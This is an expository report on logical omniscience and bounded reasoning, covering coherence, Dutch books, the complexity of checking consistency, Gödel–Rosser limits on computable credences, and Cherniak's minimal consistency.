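# Logical omniscience and the limits of a bounded reasoner's beliefs about its own future beliefs

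## Logical omniscience and the two kinds of uncertainty

Logical omniscience is the property of believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs and being certain of every logical truth. Nobody has it. A person can learn the rules of arithmetic without ever knowing most of what they imply, and a computer with the same rules in memory is in much the same position. Yet the property follows from both standard mathematical models of belief, the one logicians use for knowledge and the one statisticians and philosophers use for degrees of belief. These models are therefore poor descriptions of a bounded reasoner, which has finite time, memory and computing power. They leave out the process of thinking, including the fact that a reasoner will change its mind as it continues to think.

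### Credence, coherence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents coherence as the degree-of-belief counterpart of consistency among plain beliefs.

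Conditioning is the standard rule for changing credences when evidence comes in. After learning E, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H should be

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

where the credences on the right are the ones she held beforehand. Suppose that Anna draws a coin from a box in which half the coins are fair and the other half have heads on both sides. Her credence that she holds a two-headed coin is 1/2. She tosses it and sees heads. Her earlier credence in "two-headed, and it lands heads" was 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and her earlier credence in heads, whichever coin she had, was 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Her new credence that the coin is two-headed is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. Tails would have sent it to 0.

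Anna got the "× 1" by working out that a coin with two heads has to land heads. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI safety, makes this step central in its entry on logical uncertainty, because nobody can say how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis without knowing what the hypothesis implies. Working that out takes no effort for a coin, but if the hypothesis were a physical theory whose equations take a year to solve, Anna could have the observation and still be unable to condition on it.

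### How the models produce omniscience

The possible-worlds model of knowledge goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding text of its field according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*. A possible world is a complete way things might be, in which every sentence is either true or false. In this model, a person knows a claim when it is true in every world she considers possible.

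Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, gives a small example with three sentences: pandas live in Washington, the philosopher Quine came from Ohio, and people at Harvard call rabbits "gavagai". Jill believes the first, and believes that the other two are either both true or both false. Of the eight combinations of true and false, two fit her beliefs. Any sentence that follows from her beliefs is true in both combinations, so in the model she believes it, however long and complicated it is.

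Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives the general argument. Kφ means that the agent knows φ, which is defined as φ being true in every world she considers possible. Suppose she knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Both are then true in each of those worlds, so ψ is true in each of them too, and therefore Kψ. She also knows every tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not", because tautologies are true in all worlds.

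None of this accounts for the effort of reasoning. Parikh calls it absurd that someone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) should therefore know all its theorems. He adds that even Jill would have to do the calculation before she could say what she believes. She has eight combinations to consider, and each additional sentence doubles that number.

In the Bayesian model, where beliefs come in degrees, certainty about logical truths is simply one of the axioms. Closure under consequence takes one more step. If A entails B, then B is true in exactly two kinds of case: those in which A is true, and those in which B is true without A. These exclude each other, so

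P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

If A entails B, a coherent person is at least as confident of B as of A, and if she is certain of A, she is certain of everything A entails. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* states the assumption in its usual form, that agents give credence 1 to all necessary truths.

People violate the inequality even in cases far simpler than a theorem. Parikh takes an example from Daniel Kahneman's 2002 Nobel lecture, in which respondents read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. Of those asked, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. A minute's thought corrects this mistake, but most failures of logical omniscience can't be corrected so easily.

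Conditioning cannot introduce an imperfect reasoner into the model either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* lists the preservation of certainties among the elementary consequences of conditioning, which means that a claim with credence 1 keeps credence 1 whatever the evidence. (If P(H) = 1, then "H and E" is exactly as probable as E, and the fraction in the rule above equals 1.) A claim with credence 0 stays at 0 for a similar reason. A coherent reasoner starts with credence 1 or 0 in every logical claim, so conditioning never changes those credences. The model therefore cannot represent logical learning, a change of credence caused by reasoning without any new observation.

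Logical learning is nonetheless familiar. Parikh opens with Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates asks a slave boy how long the side of a square must be for it to have twice the area of a square of side two. The boy answers four, which gives an area of sixteen when he needs eight. He then tries three, which gives nine. Socrates suggests the diagonal of the original square and the boy, after some questioning, agrees. Socrates concludes that the boy had these notions in him all along. Parikh observes that this makes it puzzling why Socrates had to take him through the deduction.

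### A coin and a digit of pi

The boy was unsure of something that his other beliefs already settled. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish this from ordinary ignorance with a thought experiment about a computer with one input wire and one output wire. A person knows exactly what program the computer runs but not what it will output. She may be missing the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss she did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, and she can remove it only by looking at the coin. Or she may have everything she needs but not have worked out the answer, for instance because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. This is logical uncertainty, which thinking alone could remove.

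The two kinds of uncertainty feel alike to the reasoner. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and expects readers to give each value a credence of about 1/10, as they would for a fair ten-sided die. That seems sensible, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they would distrust the methods of anyone who was almost sure, for no reason, that this digit was a 9.

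But a credence of 1/10 is incoherent. One claim entails another when there is no possible case in which the first is true and the second false. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 entails that it is a 7, because the calculation that produces the digit has the same result in every possible world. By the inequality above, a coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. The argument doesn't extend to a coin that landed heads, because the coin could have landed tails while 1 + 1 was still 2. Logic textbooks also have a weaker "if … then" on which any truth implies any other, including the result of a coin toss, but the inequality requires entailment. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the negation of the claim, and the coherent credence is 0.

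So if a reasoner assigns a credence of 1/10 to each of the ten possible digits, all ten credences violate the axioms, even though they add up to 1. Coherence requires a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in each of the others, and the reasoner can achieve that only by computing the digit or by luck.

Chess gives the same result without involving numbers. The game is finite, so in principle one can label every position by working backwards from those in which play is over. A position is a forced win for White if White is to move and at least one move leads to a position already labelled as a forced win, or if Black is to move and every move leads to one. Working back to the opening position would settle whether White can force a win, but nobody has done this, and nobody knows the answer. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper from the research institute SRI, describes a hypothetical game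 between two computer agents.

One player asks whether the other knows the rules. The other says yes, so the first infers that it must also know whether White has a forced win. The other reflects and agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. They mistakenly apply the possible-worlds model to themselves, assuming that an agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs.

Some philosophers would deny that these cases involve uncertainty about mathematics. On their view, a person who says "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" may be ignorant only of a fact about words. Schwarz takes this proposal seriously but thinks it does not explain the hard cases. It does fit someone walking about in a T-shirt who says he does not know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, though he is quite sure it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. He just doesn't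 know the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, a person who doubts that a dodecahedron has twelve faces may just not know the word. Schwarz's own example of a hard case, from chess, is persuasive. He makes a move that allows checkmate in two. Afterwards someone could take him through the replies one at a time, and none of them would be news to him. He had all the information, including any relevant facts about words, but had not put it together.

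A little more thought would have prevented Schwarz's blunder, but a bounded reasoner can't settle whether White has a forced win just by thinking a little longer. Logical uncertainty ranges from such oversights to questions that no computer will ever finish working out.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 also proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Good's book of that year, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, uses "contradiction (in a body of beliefs)" as a technical term. Hintikka faced the problem in its possible-worlds form. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, discussed it in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* in 1967. That same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the inequality should apply to a reasoner only once the reasoner has proved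 the entailment.

### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for having coherent credences, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns betting. It assumes that a person's credence in a claim sets the price at which she will buy or sell a ticket that pays out if the claim is true. At a credence of 0.3, for example, a ticket that pays $10 costs $3. If her credences are incoherent, a bookie can put together a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that are each fair by her own prices but together lose her money whatever happens.

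In Parikh's example, a woman called Carol has credence 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". The 0.8 is too high, because the probability of "X or Y" can't be greater than the probabilities of X and Y added together. Using tickets that pay $10, the bookie bets $3 on X, $3 on Y and $2 against "X or Y".

| What happens | Bet on X | Bet on Y | Bet against "X or Y" | Bookie's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
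| Neither | −$3 | −$3 | +$8 | $2 |
| X only | +$7 | −$3 | −$2 | $2 |
| Y only | −$3 | +$7 | −$2 | $2 |
| Both | +$7 | +$7 | −$2 | $12 |

Carol loses at least $2 in every row. Parikh's comment is that nothing stops her from having such credences, and that they are unwise.

Now suppose the bookie knows a logical fact that his customer does not. She has credence 1/10 that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and he has computed the digit. If it is a 7, he pays her $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and makes $9. If it is anything else, he sells her the ticket for $1 and keeps the dollar. A bookie who had peeked at a tossed coin could make money in the same way, but his bet would not be a Dutch book, because it would lose in the possible case where the coin landed the other way. There is no possible case in which the bookie's bet on the digit loses, so it is a Dutch book by the formal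 definition, and the customer could have foreseen her loss only by computing the digit herself.

The bookie can guarantee a profit without knowing the answer. Suppose that two claims about a long computation exclude each other, but that it takes a page of proof to see this. The customer has not seen the proof and gives each claim a credence of 0.6. The bookie, who knows only that the claims exclude each other, sells her a ticket on each for $6 that pays $10 if the claim is true. She pays $12 and can collect at most $10, so she loses at least $2 whether one claim is true or neither is.

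This considerably weakens the argument as a demand on bounded reasoners. Carol can find her mistake with pencil and paper, so it is fair to fault her for it. The customer with the digit of pi has only failed to finish a computation, and calling her irrational for that assumes from the start that she must be logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but restrict the bookie to strategies that an efficient algorithm could produce.

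All of these people know they have more thinking to do. Before her toss, Anna could say exactly where her credence might go, to 2/3 if she saw heads and to 0 if she saw tails. The customer can do much the same for her digit, provided she finishes the calculation. It is much harder to say what a mathematician should expect of her credence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their own credence in the conjecture, and they ask how much such a result ought to raise it. The mathematician may be sure that further results will come and change her credence, without knowing what they are or what she will make of them. The problem is what she can believe now about her future beliefs, if thinking will change them.

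## Why no finite reasoner can be consistent with every tenable theory

The mathematician who expects her credence in the twin prime conjecture to change can't make her present beliefs fully consistent in the meantime. One reason is that checking beliefs against each other can take far longer than anyone has. A faster reasoner could check more of them, but some consistency requirements are impossible for any reasoner that follows a program, even one with unlimited time.

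In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) calls a bounded reasoner's position the "finitary predicament." He adds that a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and until the heat death of the universe to use them, would be in the same predicament.

### Checking every row

Jill had eight combinations of true and false to consider for her three sentences about pandas, Quine and rabbits. A truth table lists these combinations, one per row. A set of beliefs is consistent if at least one row makes all of them true.

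Comparing beliefs two at a time is not enough to show that they are consistent. An example of Cherniak's includes the beliefs that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. If we add the belief that the dam will hold, any two of the three can be true together, but not all three. A person with 138 beliefs could therefore compare all 9,453 pairs, find no contradiction, and still have inconsistent beliefs.

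The number 138 comes from Cherniak's 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*. He imagines a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for twenty billion years, an estimate at the time of the universe's age, it could not finish the truth table for a belief system with 138 logically independent propositions.

The arithmetic is correct. If a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. At one row per crossing, the computer checks about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows in twenty billion years, or 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds. That is just enough for 137 propositions, whose table has 2¹³⁷ rows, or 1.7 × 10⁴¹, but not for 138, whose table has 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Present-day figures (a proton 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres across and a universe 13.8 billion years old) lower the limit to 135 propositions.

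Better hardware helps little, because each additional proposition doubles the size of the table. A computer a million times faster could handle about twenty more propositions. If every one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were such a computer, together they could handle about 400 propositions.

People have many more than 400 beliefs, but they don't have to check them with a truth table, which is the only method the calculation covers. Someone with 138 simple beliefs about 138 different towns can see at once that they don't conflict. A truth table is a last resort for beliefs with complicated logical connections, so how much the calculation limits a reasoner depends largely on whether a quicker method always exists.

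### Quicker methods

Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem: given some statements built with "and", "or" and "not", does any row of their truth table make them all true? A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly.

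Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as factoring shows. Artemov and Kuznets (2014) point out in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* that someone who has the product of two very large primes has all the information needed to work out the primes, but that neither people nor computers can do it. If someone suggests two primes, a single multiplication shows whether they are the right ones. Satisfiability is similar, because a row that makes every belief true may be very hard to find, but anyone can check it once it is found.

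Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a program can quickly rewrite any other problem in NP, including factoring, as a satisfiability problem. A fast general method for checking beliefs would therefore also break the codes that depend on factoring. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think there isn't one, but that claim depends on P ≠ NP, which is still a conjecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes.

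Working out what one's beliefs imply is harder in one respect than showing that they are consistent. A single row of the truth table can show that beliefs are consistent, but showing that they imply a further claim requires excluding every row in which the beliefs are true and the claim is false, and nobody knows a way of doing this that is always short. Artemov and Kuznets note that this second problem is co-NP-complete, which means that its complement is NP-complete. On the usual assumptions, even a reasoner that always guessed right could not solve it quickly, because it would have no short way to confirm the guess.

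Checking coherence is no easier when credences lie between 0 and 1. Carol's credences were 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y". They are coherent only if the rows of the truth table can be given non-negative weights that add up to 1, with the rows where each proposition is true adding up to Carol's credence in it. No such weights exist, so Carol is incoherent. With many more propositions, the number of rows is astronomical. But if any weighting fits n credences, then by linear algebra there is one that uses at most n + 1 rows. A program can check that short list quickly, so the problem is in NP.

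Testing credences for coherence is NP-complete, a result Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou published in 1988. It is at least as hard as satisfiability because a person who gives credence 1 to each of her beliefs is coherent exactly when those beliefs are consistent.

These results concern worst cases. NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest inputs grows with their length, and it implies nothing about how hard a particular set of 138 beliefs is to check. If every belief is a plain fact or a rule of the form "if A and B, then C", a program can check the whole set in time proportional to its length. Satisfiability programs routinely solve chip design problems with hundreds of thousands of propositions, but they fail to finish in a reasonable time on much smaller problems that encode factoring problems.

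Nobody seems to know where human beliefs fall in this range. Some inconsistencies have little to do with complexity. Cherniak attributes many of them to the way memory is divided. People might use one group of beliefs at work and another at home, for example, so they seldom think of the conflicting beliefs at the same time.

A reasoner could also skip the testing and generate its credences in a way that guarantees coherence. The crudest way is to pick one row of the table and believe whatever is true in it. Such a reasoner can evaluate any sentence quickly and never contradicts itself, but it is certain about everything without evidence. If the row must also fit what the reasoner already knows, finding one is the satisfiability problem again.

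Bayesian networks are a much more sensible version of the idea. For each proposition, the network stores how probable it is given the few others on which it directly depends. With 138 propositions that each depend on at most three others, that takes at most 1,104 numbers, instead of one for each of the 2¹³⁸ rows. Any choice of these numbers yields coherent credences. The difficulty reappears when one calculates a credence from the network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is in general at least as hard as solving an NP-complete problem.

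A reasoner might instead form beliefs only when asked. *Typical models* (2011) calls reasoning oblivious if it answers each question without regard to earlier answers. Suppose exactly one of three keys fails to open a door, and the reasoner doesn't know which. Each key has a 2/3 chance of working, so an oblivious reasoner that gives the more likely answer will say that each key works. Together, these answers contradict its knowledge that one key fails. A reasoner that takes its earlier answers into account will say that the third key doesn't work. This avoids the contradiction, but keeping track of the answers takes time, and which key it rejects depends only on the order of the questions.

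### What no program can do

The table is finite when there are finitely many propositions. But arithmetic has sentences about all the whole numbers, and no finite table covers these. A reasoner can still check a finite part of its beliefs for propositional consistency with a finite set of sentences, "but that's about it", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it.

Let P be a credence function for the sentences of arithmetic. P is computable if a single program can calculate the credence of any given sentence to any number of decimal places, however long that takes. Even so, no computable and coherent P gives credence 1 to every axiom of Peano arithmetic.

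To prove this, suppose there were such a P. One could then use it to build a theory T, as follows. List all the sentences of arithmetic as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Let ψ be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, beginning with some tautology, which has credence 1. At each step, take the next sentence φ from the list. By coherence,

P(ψ and φ) + P(ψ and not φ) = P(ψ).

Since P(ψ) is positive, at least one of the two credences on the left is positive too. We calculate both to more and more decimal places until one is clearly positive, then add φ or "not φ" to T accordingly. The new, longer ψ again has positive credence, so we can repeat the process with the next sentence.

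The theory T has four properties:

- A program can say whether any given sentence is in T, by carrying out the construction until it reaches that sentence.
- T is complete, meaning that it contains φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ.
- T is consistent. A contradiction would follow from finitely many sentences of T, and the conjunction of those sentences has positive credence, whereas contradictions have credence 0.
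- T contains every axiom of Peano arithmetic. If φ is an axiom, then "not φ" has credence 0, so the construction never chooses it.

J. Barkley Rosser strengthened Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1936. The result, the Gödel–Rosser theorem, rules out a theory with all four properties, so there is no such P.

T cannot exist, for the following reason. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes. For each program e, let S(e) be the sentence "e, run on its own code, finishes and prints 0". Let D be a program that takes the code of a program e and looks up whether S(e) is in T, then prints 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Suppose D is run on its own code. If it prints 0, then S(D) is true and Peano arithmetic proves it, so S(D) is in T, and D should have printed 1. If it prints 1, then Peano arithmetic proves that S(D) is false, so S(D) is not in T, and D should have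 printed 0.

The theorem also holds for Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory than Peano arithmetic to which the Gödel–Rosser theorem still applies. Robinson arithmetic consists of seven elementary statements about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, such as x + 0 = x. Because there are only seven, the construction can begin with their conjunction as ψ, and it then requires only that P give ψ a credence above 0. Every computable, coherent credence function must therefore give the conjunction a credence of exactly 0, so a perfectly coherent reasoner that follows a program has to be certain that at least one of the seven statements is false.

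A reasoner can be both computable and coherent. One example is a reasoner who is convinced that zero is the only number, so that the number after zero is zero again. To evaluate a sentence about all numbers, she checks it for zero. Her credences are all 0 or 1, a program can calculate them, and they obey every axiom of probability. She is like the reasoner who picks one row of the truth table. Both need little computation to be coherent because they give every other possibility probability 0.

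A reasoner is non-dogmatic if it gives credence 1 only to sentences that its axioms prove and credence 0 only to sentences that they refute. Such a reasoner cannot be both coherent and computable, even if it has no axioms of arithmetic. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) states that a logically omniscient agent's beliefs are not computable in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". This can't be true of the woman who believes only in zero, so the claim must assume that the agent is non-dogmatic.

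Non-dogmatism gives a short proof. Given any sentence, a program could search for a proof of it while calculating the reasoner's credence in it ever more precisely. If the sentence is a logical truth, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, the calculation eventually shows that the credence is below 1. The program would therefore determine whether any given sentence is a logical truth, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

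A reasoner can avoid this problem by limiting what it has beliefs about. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can decide every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, so a computable reasoner can be coherent and right about every sentence in that language. The calculation can take so long, however, that this is of little practical use. A reasoner could also search for a proof and give no answer until it finds one. It will not contradict itself if its axioms are consistent, but someone waiting for an answer cannot tell whether the search will ever end.

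### Tenable theories

"Tenable theory" has no standard formal definition. In this report, a theory is tenable if the reasoner has not refuted it with its evidence and reasoning so far. Rival theories contradict each other, so nobody can believe all the tenable ones. To be consistent with all of them, a reasoner needs only coherent credences that assign each tenable theory a value above 0.

A coherent, computable reasoner with credences in every sentence of arithmetic cannot be consistent with every tenable theory. Robinson arithmetic is tenable because nobody has refuted its seven axioms, yet every such reasoner gives their conjunction credence 0.

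Another, simpler obstacle is that some tenable theories are contradictory. Before 1902 the logician Gottlob Frege had good reason to think that the laws from which he derived arithmetic were consistent. Then Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they implied that there is a set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which would contain itself if and only if it did not. Until someone found this contradiction, Frege's system was tenable for everyone. Coherence requires credence 0 in a contradictory theory, so anyone who thought Frege might be right was incoherent. To avoid this, a reasoner would have to recognise every contradictory theory in advance, which would amount to deciding which statements are logical truths.

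Scientific theories add the labour of working out what they predict. A Bayesian who takes several theories seriously uses a weighted mixture. If her credences in the theories are w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and each theory gives some event E a probability Pᵢ(E), then her credence in E should be

P(E) = w₁P₁(E) + w₂P₂(E) + w₃P₃(E) + …

Suppose she has three theories with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first gives E a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.4. The third has equations that take a year to solve. Her credence in E should be 0.57 plus 0.2 times the third theory's unknown probability for E, so it could be anything from 0.57 to 0.77. If E happens, she still won't know how to update her credence in the third theory. If the theory implied that E was impossible, it has been refuted. If it implied that E was certain, her credence in it should rise from 0.2 to 0.26.

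*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters who differ in this way. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she reasons about and is smaller than it, so she cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about it. The standard mathematical model of Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which mixes all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable.

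Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable version can include every computable theory. Suppose a program predicts a sequence of zeros and ones by giving, at each step, a credence that the next digit is 1. For any such program, we can construct a sequence whose next digit is 0 if the credence is 1/2 or more, and 1 otherwise. This sequence is computable, because we can generate it by running the predictor and applying this rule. At every step, the predictor gives the wrong digit a credence of at least 1/2.

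Laplace's rule is a simple predictor. After k ones in n digits, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next digit being 1.

| Digits so far | Credence that the next digit is 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

A child would notice that the digits alternate, but Laplace's rule never gives the right digit a credence above 1/2. Mixing in the theory that the digits alternate repairs the rule, but the repaired predictor is a different program, and a different sequence defeats it.

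However a computable mixture is repaired, it must give a weight of 0 to the true theory of the sequence that defeats it, even though no observation will ever refute that theory. Suppose the weight were 1/1,000. The true theory assigns probability 1 to each digit, so the mixture must give the first n digits together a probability of at least 1/1,000. But the mixture's credence in the right digit is never above 1/2, so it gives the first n digits a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. After ten digits that is 1/1,024, which is less than 1/1,000. Any positive weight leads to the same contradiction, though a smaller weight may take more digits to produce it.

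One can fairly object that natural processes don't run our predictors and then do the opposite. Putnam's sequence also takes slightly longer to compute than the predictor's own forecasts. If a reasoner has more time than some limit, it can list all the programs that run within that limit and mix their predictions, and the sequence will not be on the list. So a bounded reasoner can keep an open mind about theories that take much less computation than its own thinking. But Emmy's world contains many things that are not so easy to compute, including other reasoners and any fact that depends on her own credences.

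### Learning from examples

So far the reasoner has had to be coherent at every moment. A weaker requirement is that its credences converge to coherent ones, as those of logical inductors do. A program could then revise its credences forever, approaching final values that it never reaches. The proof about Peano arithmetic doesn't apply to such a program, because one can't read the final values off it at any stage.

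But one might also want such a reasoner to gain confidence in a generalisation by checking its cases. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and one can check any particular even number by a finite calculation. If the conjecture is true and the reasoner goes on verifying cases without end, it seems that its credence in the conjecture should approach 1. The same seems to hold for every true generalisation whose cases one can check.

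A non-dogmatic reasoner can't become certain of every true generalisation whose cases can be checked, because Gödel's theorem supplies some that the axioms don't prove, and the reasoner keeps its credence in those below 1 for ever. Requiring only that a reasoner never end up certain that a true sentence is false doesn't remove the conflict. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that a reasoner whose credences a program can approach, and which comes to believe all the true generalisations of this kind, will end up disbelieving some true sentences that are one step more complicated.

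The twin prime conjecture has the more complicated form "for every number n, there is a pair of twin primes above n". If it were false, there would be a last pair, so for some N, "there are no twin primes above N" would be a true generalisation whose cases can each be checked. The reasoner would end up with credence 1 in that generalisation and therefore, by coherence, credence 0 in the conjecture. In the same way, it ends up with credence 0 in every false sentence of the form "for every x there is a y".

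Now suppose the reasoner also ended up with a positive credence in every true sentence of that form. Its final credence would then be positive for exactly the true ones. A final credence is positive when there are a stage and a fraction above 0 such that the credence stays above that fraction at every later stage. This condition has the opposite form, "there is an x such that for every y". We could therefore mechanically translate every sentence of the first form into one of the second form that is true in exactly the same cases. Stephen Kleene proved in the 1940s that no such translation exists, so at least one true sentence of the first form must end up with a credence of 0.

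A finite reasoner must accept at least one of four failures. It can remain incoherent even in the limit, end up certain of some falsehoods, use credences that no program can approach, or keep some doubt about certain true generalisations however many cases it verifies. Logical inductors have the last of these failures. It seems the mildest, since a careful person has similar doubts about any generalisation that she has only tested.

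### Is approximate consistency enough?

Real reasoners can be too inconsistent for the idealised model of perfect rationality to be a harmless approximation. If someone's best action depends on a deduction as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, she is no more likely to choose it than if she guessed. Economists defend the model by comparing it to the ideal gas laws, which treat molecules as tiny elastic spheres and still predict the behaviour of real gases well. Cherniak thinks that in many situations a better comparison is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once wrongly thought escaped from burning things.

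The errors can be large. Someone with a credence of 1/10 in each possible value of a distant digit of pi is off by 0.9 on the correct value. No program can keep all its errors small. If a program's credences were all within some fixed margin, smaller than 1/2, of coherent credences that are certain of Peano arithmetic, it would give every theorem a credence above 1/2 and the negation of every theorem a credence below 1/2.

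If the program D from earlier is changed to print 1 when the credence in S(e) is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise, running it on its own code produces the same contradiction as before. Every computable credence function is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 about some sentence that Peano arithmetic can settle. A reasoner that gives every sentence a credence of 1/2, without doing any reasoning, is never wrong by more than 1/2, so no program can have a smaller worst error.

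Even with finitely many propositions, tolerance is awkward to define. There are eight beliefs like "A or B or not C", one for each way of putting in or leaving out "not". They cannot all be true, because each row of the truth table makes exactly one of them false. Yet someone who thinks all the rows equally likely has a credence of 7/8 in each belief, which is coherent. A test that allows errors of 1/8 would therefore pass someone who is certain of all eight. But a theorem that Johan Håstad proved in 1997 implies that, for any tolerance below 1/8, telling consistent sets of such beliefs from sets whose error exceeds the tolerance is as hard as an NP-complete problem.

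Practical systems use a consistency test that takes little computation but is sometimes wrong. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (2017) describes a system with levels of belief, where higher levels allow more reasoning. Its consistency test is "intentionally naive" so that the level alone limits how much computation it takes. The test treats a set of statements as potentially inconsistent if a claim and its negation both appear anywhere in them. It therefore flags "A or B" together with "not A or C", even though both can easily be true at once. For sentences without "all" and "some", the system's answers are all correct at a high enough level, but they take more computation.

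A shortcut of this kind must sometimes give a different answer from the exact method, or it would be exact itself. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* makes this point about theories of how people choose between explanations. A psychologist can't hold both that people compute the exact function and that they follow an inexact shortcut for it. Likewise, the claim that people are approximately coherent has content only if one says on which questions they depart from coherence, and by how much.

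The reply is strong when the reasoner faces only a limited set of questions. Running the program D once settles the sentence that defeats D. This takes barely longer than calculating the credence itself, so a reasoner with that much more time can correct the mistake. There will be another such sentence that the reasoner gets wrong, but it may never have a reason to consider that sentence. Cherniak goes further and argues that trying to remove every inconsistency would be irrational for a finite creature that wants to stay alive, because it nearly always has something better to do with the time. He also does not fault a person for failing to make an inference that would take longer than the universe will last.

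Cherniak asks instead for minimal consistency: a believer must eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise in her beliefs, but not necessarily all. If she didn't have to eliminate any, nobody could predict her actions from her beliefs, since she might act on the opposite of any belief. The condition is vague about which inconsistencies she must eliminate. Cherniak leaves that to a psychological theory of which inferences people find easy and which beliefs they are likely to recall together.

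## Rules for credence that do not require logical omniscience

Any rule more exact than Cherniak's has to give the right answer in a case from Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021). Professor Moriarty has given John Watson a logic problem that takes experienced logicians hours, and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Watson can read the note, which takes only a tiny effort, or answer without it.

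Watson may obviously read the note, but the standard theory implies that he shouldn't. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the answer is yes. If that is a truth of logic, a coherent Watson already has credence 1 in it, so he would gain nothing by reading the note and would waste the effort. Coherence even requires him to be certain, before he sees the note, that the word on it is "yes", because he is sure that the note gives the right answer and sure that the right answer is yes.

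A more ordinary Watson might give each answer a credence of 1/2. He expects to be certain of one of them once he reads the note, and he thinks it equally likely to be either. A good theory should allow both this ignorance and this forecast, but it should still rule out thinking "it is sunny and windy" more likely than "it is sunny".

### Coherence as an ideal

Many Bayesians reply that logical omniscience is an ideal people can only approximate. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci, 2018) rejects this view but sets out the best argument for it, from the philosopher David Christensen. In his example, Kelly believes that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one. Cherry believes only the general claim about cubs. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry merely lacks a fact, but Kelly has failed to think through what she already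 believes. Christensen argues that someone who made no mistakes like Kelly's would be logically omniscient. He sees nothing odd in an ideal that nobody reaches, since even Garry Kasparov falls short of ideal chess.

Dogramaci thinks Kelly is at fault because the conclusion is one step away and she ought to care about it. He follows Gilbert Harman, who held that people should avoid cluttering their minds with pointless conclusions, such as that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. A believer can leave a question alone, unlike a chess player, who has to move when her turn comes.

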